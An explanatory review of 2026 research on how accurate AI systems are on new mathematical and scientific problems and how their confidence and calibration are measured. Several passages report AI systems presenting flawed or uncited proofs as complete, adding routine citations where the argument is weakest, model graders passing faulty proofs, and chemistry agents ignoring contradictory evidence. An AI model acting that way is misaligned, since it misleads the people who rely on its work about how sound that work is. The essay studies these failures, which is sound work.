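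Aletheia A used this rule to rule out the space in problem 7. But such spaces can be infinite, and the halving argument then needs extra assumptions that the proof did not supply. The rest of the answer depended on that step, including a second argument that relied on the same claim. The mistake somewhat resembles the base-10 answers to base-9 sums, since in both cases a rule that holds in the usual setting was applied where it may not hold.

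Aletheia's final check missed the gap. It marked the proof as fixable, and the revised version still contained the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a stricter procedure on only the first argument of the answer, running a checking agent ten times. The agent rejected the proof in nine runs. In the tenth, it accepted the faulty step at the start without examining it carefully.

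*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from many more proofs, though not from research questions. Five models wrote full proofs for 272 reworded problems from advanced textbooks and university examinations. Forty-eight specialists graded the proofs on a scale where 0.25 means a fundamental failure of logic and 0.9, the minimum to pass, means a complete argument with small gaps in the explanation. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%.

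Accuracy varied widely between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where the solver often has to construct a new object such as a counterexample. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving templates and weak at construction. Their data fit that conclusion, but the study did not match the subjects for difficulty, so the combinatorics problems may also have been harder in other ways. Gemini 3.0 Pro's overall score also suggests that not all models had this weakness, even in 2025.

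Gonzalez and colleagues also had seven models grade the proofs, and some of them accepted proofs that the specialists had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores that were up to 0.18 too high on average. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the specialists passed 67.7%, so it must have passed more than a fifth of all the proofs against the specialists' judgement. These models are now old, but a user who asks one model to check another's proof still risks having a flawed proof accepted.

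*The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026), a mathematician's account of several months of geometry research with OpenAI's Codex, suggests where some of these gaps come from. The model usually had the right definitions and theorems available, but when the argument became uncertain, it sometimes switched to a more familiar related problem or polished an incomplete idea. In one case it simplified a space to an attractive, well-known one by applying a rotation to one part. This was wrong because the rotation acted on two parts at once. Hofer thinks such models do well when the framework is already clear and lose direction while it is still changing. This is one person's experience, without a count of successes and failures, but it describes a drift from new to familiar material that a test with fixed questions would mostly miss.

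### The second batch, with referees

In the February trial, the organisers did not grade the answers or enforce their rule against human mathematical input. They ran the systems themselves in the next round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes. They chose ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages and gave each system 24 hours. They tested the commercial model GPT-5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses that make several models work together. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that 30 mathematicians refereed the answers over two days in June without knowing which system had written them. They rated each answer as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or rejected.

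For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer earned one of the top two grades. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this total combines four systems' successes, so no single system scored 70%. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems. According to its developers' report, *ProofCouncil* (2026), repeated connection failures kept it from answering a seventh. GPT-5.5 Pro, asked once per problem, passed on four of the nine problems the report analyses. It cost about $117 in total, compared with $3,186 for the best system.

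That is a large improvement on the two correct answers in February, although the problems were different and answers that needed small repairs could pass. It is still far below what the same systems achieve on ordinary exam questions. Moskowitz writes that some of the remaining answers were wrong, while others were correct but followed published work so closely, without citing it, that referees would have rejected them as plagiarism. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, said that referees noticed many citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument was hardest. That pattern would mislead a reader who judges a proof by how thorough it looks.

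*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a paper by another group, used the referees' reports but excluded the system with the most errors and kept only answers on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 were flawed. This should not be read as an error rate, because referees may agree more readily on a proof with an obvious fault.

Later systems have higher reported scores on the same ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives 10 out of 10 for a system called Ansatz, which ran without web access. However, that figure comes from the system's own developers. The problems had also been public since June, and turning off web access does not rule out that they were in the model's training data.

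The scoring changed with the third batch, released on 14 October. *From Solvers to Research* explains that an incorrect solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result received zero for correctness. In the earlier batches, a system lost no points for submitting a bad proof, even though a referee had to spend hours on it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

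The First Proof lemmas all have short proofs, but unsolved problems might not. Testing a system on unsolved problems shows what happens when it answers questions that may be beyond it.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an earlier version of Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia's internal checker narrowed the output to 212 answers that might be correct. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians reviewed the other 200 and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Only 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem, and the team's literature search reduced that number further.

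The 50 misreadings are unusual errors because the proofs were valid. Many of the problems use terms with more than one accepted definition, and Aletheia had not received the conventions of the website that lists them. The wrong definition often made a problem trivial. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had stated the problem incorrectly. The flawed share is also somewhat uncertain, because most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant field and the team asked them to prioritise speed.

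Two months later, the newer versions of Aletheia gave three wrong or inadequate proofs out of twelve on First Proof. Feng and colleagues see this as a promising increase in accuracy and link it to improvements in both the agent and its base models. They may be right, but part of the difference probably comes from the problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker accepts every correct proof and one in five wrong ones. If the system solves 50 problems out of 100 correctly, the checker accepts 50 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the system solves only 5 correctly, the checker accepts 5 correct proofs and 19 wrong ones, so 79% are wrong. A system that seems reliable on moderately hard questions can therefore give its users mostly wrong answers on very hard ones, even though its checker works equally well on both.

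FrontierMath Erdős keeps wrong answers out of its count of solved tasks. To solve one of its 68 tasks, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that it settles the stated conjecture, not a similar one. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at every task, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two tasks (3%), and the other four models solved none.

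Epoch AI designed the test partly in response to Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The test uses a fixed list and a fixed budget, so it records failures as well. The format probably understates mathematical ability, however, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Standard results not yet in Lean's library can be especially expensive to recreate.

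Two out of 68 is also weak support for the second premise. Mathematicians have given most of Bloom's problems a good deal of attention over the past few decades, and a capable mathematician with three days for each would presumably solve very few. The low score shows that the problems are difficult, but it does not show that Astra does worse on new work than on equally difficult old work.

### The announcements of 2026

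Several results from outside such tests count against the second premise in its unqualified form, that models do badly on synthesis. One is the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model produced the disproof in May 2026 using a construction from algebraic number theory, a field some distance from plane geometry. Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and that many others considered it worthy of a leading journal because of its new method. In Epoch AI's paper, Bloom counts the result among three AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that he regards as a turning point.

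In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. A counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Others verified this one by computer within a day. But experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

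These cases show that models can contribute to real synthesis. They are weak evidence of how often an attempt succeeds, because nobody has published the failures. OpenAI's August release of results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, raised the question of novelty again. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Liu describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, which an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since few people can have read many of the papers in that time. OpenAI did not give the impression that every result was settled,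 but it left a very large amount of checking to others.

Liu writes that OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. These preprints apparently belong to the October release. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after they were fixed.

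Liu presents OSVerify as one of "our systems", and so has an interest in its success. According to the notes, unnamed experts confirmed the mistakes, so the claim lacks clear independent support. Even if the claim is accurate, it describes a milder failure than the one in problem 7, where the gap destroyed the proof. Mathematicians also publish errors, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) remarks that some papers in the very best journals are simply wrong. We cannot conclude from "a mistake in all eleven" that the model is less careful than a mathematician without also using the same system to check human papers on similar problems.

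In a second case from Liu, repeated AI reviews missed an error in a proof. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in twelve separate rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, and suggested corrections. Liu has the same interest here as in the first case, but this error was in Liu's own work.

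Two larger announcements followed on 20 November. Alpöge said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as a Lean file, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. He and T. Buckmaster also posted a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In September OpenAI had released a similar result for an easier version of the equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the intended one.

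As of Liu's November notes, nobody had independently checked the new Navier–Stokes proof, and its numerical part was not public. Liu also records the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, but no outside verdict on it. Both claims are important and could turn out to be right, but for now neither is evidence about how accurate models are on new questions.

### Evidence that agents did not use

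Mathematics is easier to judge than most other research because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. In laboratory work, a conclusion also has to agree with measurements, and researchers have to change their minds when it doesn't. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study of how AI systems respond to evidence, which N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues posted in April 2026.

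Researchers gave AI agents tools to run experiments and reasoning tasks from chemistry, such as working out which substances a mystery solution contains. They annotated each step in 619 tasks, whereas most benchmarks record only whether the final answer is right. In 68% of the tasks the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% it made a claim without evidence. Agents revised their output in response to contradictory results only 26% of the time. Krishnan said that an agent would keep its hypothesis or plan even when the results clearly counted against it.

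This is closer to confident error than anything in the mathematical tests, because the agent already had the information that should have lowered its confidence. However, a long task offers many chances to overlook something once, so the 68% does not mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. Science News also gives no figures for human chemists on the same tasks. The team built its agents on three ordinary language models, and when the article appeared, it was still unknown how agents with reasoning models would do on the benchmark. Jablonka considers current systems useful in science, and Krishnan thinks they suit well-defined tasks best, where the researcher knows exactly what result to expect from the work.

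## What a model's confidence is and how it is obtained

The AI systems' proofs in First Proof's February trial were "confident" in tone. Researchers also use "confidence" for at least four other things: a probability the model states, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the agreement among its answers to a repeated question, and its choice to answer instead of declining. A single answer can be confident by some of these measures and not by others. A model might write without hedging, put its chance of being right at 60% when asked, and still return the same answer in 49 of 50 runs. The third premise, that confidence does not fall when accuracy does, could therefore be true of one measure and false of another.

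### Tone and stated probability

A tester can judge tone from the text alone, for example by counting hedging words such as "perhaps" and dividing by the length of the answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, included the count and the density of such words among twelve possible signals of confidence. But tone depends heavily on the type of text. Encyclopaedia entries and proofs contain few hedges whether or not they are right, and a model trained on them will tend to write the same way.

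A tester can get a stated probability by asking the model for one. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) showed each model a question with the answer it had just given, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer was correct. This works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial ones whose internals are secret. But the model generates "90" the same way it generates any other word, and nothing in that process forces the number to match how often the model is right.

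The wording of the request may also affect the confidence a model reports. A prompt in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) warns the model that a failed attempt after a prediction of success would be a very costly mistake. A low number could reflect this warning as much as the difficulty of the task. Sometimes the model gives no usable number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) could extract one for only 39 of 50 science questions.

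### The probability of the words

A model's token probabilities also give a probability for a whole answer. For an answer s with N tokens to a prompt x, it is the product

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · P(s_N | s₁ … s_{N−1}, x).

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, so longer answers look less certain. Testers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but acknowledged that it has little theoretical justification.

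The method needs access to the token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. It also mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" share the probability even though they are the same answer. A variant called P(True) reduces this problem by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of the token for "true".

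Reasoning before answering can reverse what token probability indicates. Althoubi tested Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. In the version with 8 billion weights, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on. After a long chain of reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written, so its probability may reveal little about whether the reasoning was sound. That would explain a weaker relationship between probability and correctness, but not why the relationship reversed.

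### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and see how much the answers vary. This requires only the text of the answers, but each question now costs as much as ten or fifty. Suppose there are n possible answers and the model gives answer i in a share pᵢ of the runs. The spread of its answers is their entropy, H, and a common measure of consistency subtracts the entropy from 1 after dividing it by its maximum:

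H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

consistency = 1 − H / ln n

According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and ln n if it spreads its answers evenly over n options, so dividing entropy by ln n keeps consistency between 0 and 1. Open questions have no fixed list of options, so Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, divide by the logarithm of the number of samples. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of runs that give the most frequent answer.

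Take a question with four options, of which B is correct. A model picks C in 97% of runs and each of the other three options in 1%. Then

H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168.

Dividing by ln 4 ≈ 1.386 gives 0.121, so the consistency is about 0.88, and the model is right 1% of the time. If C had been the correct option, the consistency would still be 0.88, but the model would be right 97% of the time. The formula uses only how often each answer occurs, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The 0.88 is also not a probability of being right. A model that picks one option in 70% of runs and each of the others in 10% has a consistency of 0.32.

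Such cases are common on hard questions. Ding analysed data from 53 people in a graduate course who had asked OpenAI models difficult science questions with four options, repeating each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, but the two models were equally accurate. Part of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the order of the options rather than their content.

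Agreement among answers is still some evidence that they are right. In all twelve of Ding's combinations of model, prompt and test, more consistent answers were more often right, although the correlation was at most 0.59. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that the odds of error for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about eight times as high when their answers were inconsistent. The two models were consistent but wrong in roughly 5% to 8% of cases, and in most of these the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the prompt. Consistent errors were more common on hard tasks in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which tested AI agents. Of the 61 hard-task cases in which an agent behaved consistently, the automatic scoring marked 52 wrong. On closer inspection, about 70% of those 52 were real errors, which is still more than half of the 61 cases.

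Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them 12 and two of them 15, the probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%. With Qwen3, this probability was higher with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons, rising from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so a user would still be better off with it on, but the remaining errors are harder to spot by asking again.

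### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for multiple choice but not for sentences, since one answer can take many forms. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the question several times, usually ten, and record the answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
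3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in each group instead.

One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gave G12D. In a hypothetical case where six of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67, however the answers are phrased. If all ten name the same protein, it is 0.

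Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They scored it by discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). The method can wrongly indicate uncertainty when the grouping fails, as it did when "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups for a question about the launch of a television service.

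The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not address errors a model makes consistently, including systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times.

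*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well confidence measures detect errors that a model repeats. It called an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had a discrimination score between 0.82 and 0.92 for wrong answers that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 make sense because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. Token probability and P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors, though P(True) was still somewhat useful. Varying errors became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors did not.

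This limitation matters for new tasks because a model that uses a familiar rule where it doesn't apply, such as adding in base 10 when the problem is in base 9, could easily make the same mistake every time. Nezhurina and colleagues found something close to this in the Alice problem, where the most frequent answer to the difficult versions was wrong.

### Comparing answers from different models

A repeated mistake may still show up when other models answer the same question. Kimia Hamidieh gives the intuition in MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*: ChatGPT repeating an answer does not make it correct, and a different answer from Claude or Gemini is a reason for doubt. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a measure. They score how similar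 two answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning, and compute three quantities:

- Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 1 minus the average similarity among the target model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty (TU) is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's answers and those of a group of other models.
- Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU − AU. It is meant to capture doubt about whether the target is the right model to ask.

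Suppose the target model repeats one wrong answer, and the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to it. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is then 0 and total uncertainty (TU) is 0.7, all of it epistemic uncertainty (EU). MIT describes the total as a combination of self-consistency and disagreement between models, but adding AU and EU cancels the self-agreement term, so the total is just disagreement with the other models.

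The team tested five open models from different companies on ten tasks, using ten sampled answers per question for both AU and TU. Averaged over the models, TU had better discrimination than AU on every task. The gain was 0.15, one of the largest, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and smaller on school mathematics. On short factual questions, TU raised discrimination from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to guessing, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

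Hamidieh and colleagues name two main weaknesses. When a task has many good answers, such as summarising an article, models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would then not reveal it.

An experiment in *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the second weakness is serious. The researchers had 13 models from four families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts. One question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist. The model that wrote each question marked one of its four options as correct, and the researchers then shuffled the options and gave the questions to all the models. Since no answer is correct, independent guesses would match the marked option 25% of the time, but the models matched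 it 54% of the time. The rate was 86% when the writing model had first composed a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering models never saw that paragraph.

Some of this agreement came from clues in the questions. In the second type, for instance, the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers guessed at 340 of the questions, they matched the marked option 35% of the time on the first type and 55% on the second. The models matched it considerably more often, and the effect persisted when they had to answer without options. Models from different companies can evidently agree on an answer even when there is no fact behind it.

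Invented questions are an extreme case, and the overlap may be much smaller on real ones. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Ding compared GPT and Claude models and found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce, but only for the two smaller Claude models. So disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. It could be weaker still on new tasks, because two models that both apply the base-10 rule to a base-9 sum will give the same wrong answer.

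### Before and after solving

A tester can ask for a stated probability before the model attempts a problem or after it has answered. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both and explains that the two should differ. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the right estimate beforehand is 70%. Afterwards the estimate concerns one answer, so it should ideally be near 100% for the seven successes and near 0% for the three failures.

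Kale compared the two on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The gap in the table is the expected calibration error, an average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, measured in percentage points. Smaller gaps and higher discrimination scores are better.

| Model | Questions | Gap before | Gap after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
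| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 48.3 | 28.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 34.1 | 47.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Confidence estimates made after solving a problem usually predicted correctness better than those made before. In mathematics, Claude's estimates distinguished the problems it solved from those it failed fairly well after it had answered, but not before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that estimates improved modestly after answering, most of all in mathematics. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's estimates got worse after it had written an answer.

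A finished answer can be misleading because it looks complete. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a programming task with an estimated 45% chance of success before work began. An agent that reviewed the finished code, which looked plausible but was wrong, put the chance at 82%. This was one illustrative case, and estimates made during the work fell more often than they rose. But they fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop did not help identify the failures.

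### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by abstaining, which Li and colleagues measure as the share of sampled answers that amount to "I don't know". This measure needs only the model's text, although the prompt has to allow such a reply. Zhou and colleagues told the models to give only the letter of their chosen option, and some still refused. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the invented questions of the first type and 87% of those based on a hidden paragraph, although the subjects of both were fictitious.

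A model may answer a question even when it contains some sign of a problem. The models in this experiment identified invented concepts more reliably when asked directly whether a concept was real than when that judgement was one option in a multiple-choice question. Abstention also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. If wrong answers lose no points, even a wild guess is worthwhile. Two models with the same estimate of their chance of being right may therefore behave differently because their developers rewarded them differently.

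### Is a proof without hedging confident?

There is a reasonable case for calling such a proof confident. By convention, a mathematician who presents a proof vouches for every step not marked as doubtful. A referee is entitled to read Aletheia's polished but faulty proof for problem 7 the same way, and wastes the same amount of time on it whatever probability of being correct the model would have given it.

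But if a model writes right and wrong proofs in the same style, its tone doesn't show which are right. The lack of hedging may only reflect how people write proofs. To find out whether the model had any indication of the error, a tester would have to ask for a probability or use one of the other methods, which are harder to apply to a proof than to a short answer. If a tester asks fifty times whether the space in problem 7 exists and gets "no" every time, that shows the conclusion is consistent, but the proofs behind it could still all have gaps, whether the same or different.

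"Confident error" therefore covers two kinds of failure with different remedies. In the first, a model writes a wrong proof without hedging but gives it, say, a 30% chance of being correct when asked. That estimate is useful information, and the developer could have the system display it. Farquhar and colleagues think such information is often available for short answers, since semantic entropy reveals uncertainty that the answers do not express. In the second, the model gives the wrong proof a 95% chance and repeats it in every run. Asking the same model again will not help, so someone has to check the proof by other means. First Proof's February trial did not establish which kind of failure had occurred.

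## How calibration is measured, from single answers to whole proofs

If a model gives its proof a 30% chance of being correct and the proof fails, that one case can't show whether 30% was a good estimate. A failure would also be likely at 5%, and possible even at 90%. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a tester needs many of them. For each answer, the tester records the confidence c, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The common measures all use these pairs, but in different ways.

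### Confidence against accuracy

A reliability diagram compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident in that bin, as when its average confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 70%.

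*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) presents such diagrams for 11 models. The diagrams use ten equal bins, plus an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100% confidence, to keep claims of certainty separate from answers at, say, 93%. Some bins may be nearly empty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Each model gave confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, so the left half of its diagram would rest on very little data.

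The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b is the accuracy in the bin and conf_b the average confidence. An ECE of 0.08 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on the bins, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 80 to 90% have a confidence of 81% and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have 89% and are right 81% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the model's higher numbers belong to its worse answers.

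The ECE also ignores direction. A second measure supplies it:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. Both measures cover only answers with a usable number. The team left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because the study plan had no rule for scoring them. These were few for a study of this size, but they were the responses in which the models expressed doubt most openly.

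### Calibrated, but unable to sort right from wrong

A hypothetical model answers 100 familiar questions and 100 novel ones, each with 80% confidence. It gets 90 of the familiar questions and 70 of the novel ones right.

| | Familiar | Novel | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence (points) | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
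| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

All 200 answers fall into the same bin, and 160 of them are right, so the pooled ECE is 0 and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. But the model's confidence is off by 10 points in each group, in opposite directions. A developer could truthfully report perfect calibration on this test while users with novel questions relied on answers that were wrong 30% of the time, not the 20% implied by the model's confidence. Changing the share of novel questions would also change the pooled ECE, even if the model stayed the same.

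The constant 80% has another defect. As Wang and colleagues note, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability is the discrimination score from the previous section, whose technical name is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). With R right answers and W wrong ones,

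AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ · ties) / (R · W)

where a pair is any right answer set beside any wrong one. Here every pair is a tie, so the score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Now suppose the model gives 90% to the familiar questions and 70% to the novel ones. It is calibrated in both groups and over the whole set. The right answer has higher confidence in 42% of the pairs and the two tie in 47%, so the AUROC is about 0.66. This is above 0.5 only because confidence differs between the two groups. Within the familiar group, every answer has the same confidence, so it can't be used to identify the 10 errors.

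This happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalised miscalibration. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few high confidence values and changed only how often it used each. This made its average confidence match its accuracy more closely, but did not separate its errors from its correct answers.

A model can also be badly calibrated yet separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. If it gives 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1, however many answers are wrong. A user who took the 98% literally would be badly misled, but one who had learned the pattern could discard every answer below 99%.

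A risk-coverage curve shows what such a rule would achieve. The user accepts only answers with a confidence of at least t:

coverage(t) = accepted answers / all answers

risk(t) = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Lowering t from 100% towards zero traces the curve. For the model that gives 90% and 70%, a threshold of 90% accepts half the answers at a risk of 10%, and a threshold of 70% accepts all of them at a risk of 20%. For the model that always gives 80%, the only choices are to accept everything or nothing. The curve is often more useful than the AUROC to someone deciding when to check answers. The AUROC gives every pair of answers the same weight, but a clinic that lets software handle only the tenth of its cases with the highest confidence needs to know the error rate in that tenth.

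### What the Brier score mixes together

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (c − z)²

At 80% confidence, a right answer adds 0.2² = 0.04 and a wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64. The familiar group in the example scores (90 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.10, and the novel group scores (70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.22. Since lower is better, the model seems more than twice as bad on the novel questions, though its confidence is off by 10 points in both groups.

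For a group of answers with the same confidence c and an accuracy of p, the score has two parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part is the variance of the outcomes, which is largest when half the answers are right, and the second is the squared calibration error. The parts are 0.09 and 0.01 for the familiar group, and 0.21 and 0.01 for the novel group. The whole difference comes from the first part, so it reflects accuracy rather than calibration. A worse Brier score on novel tasks is therefore evidence for the second premise of the common account, that accuracy falls on those tasks, but it can't by itself support the third, that confidence doesn't fall with accuracy.

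### Proper scoring rules

The same formula shows why researchers use squared differences. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and may state any confidence c. Only the formula's second part depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other stated confidence gives a worse expected score.

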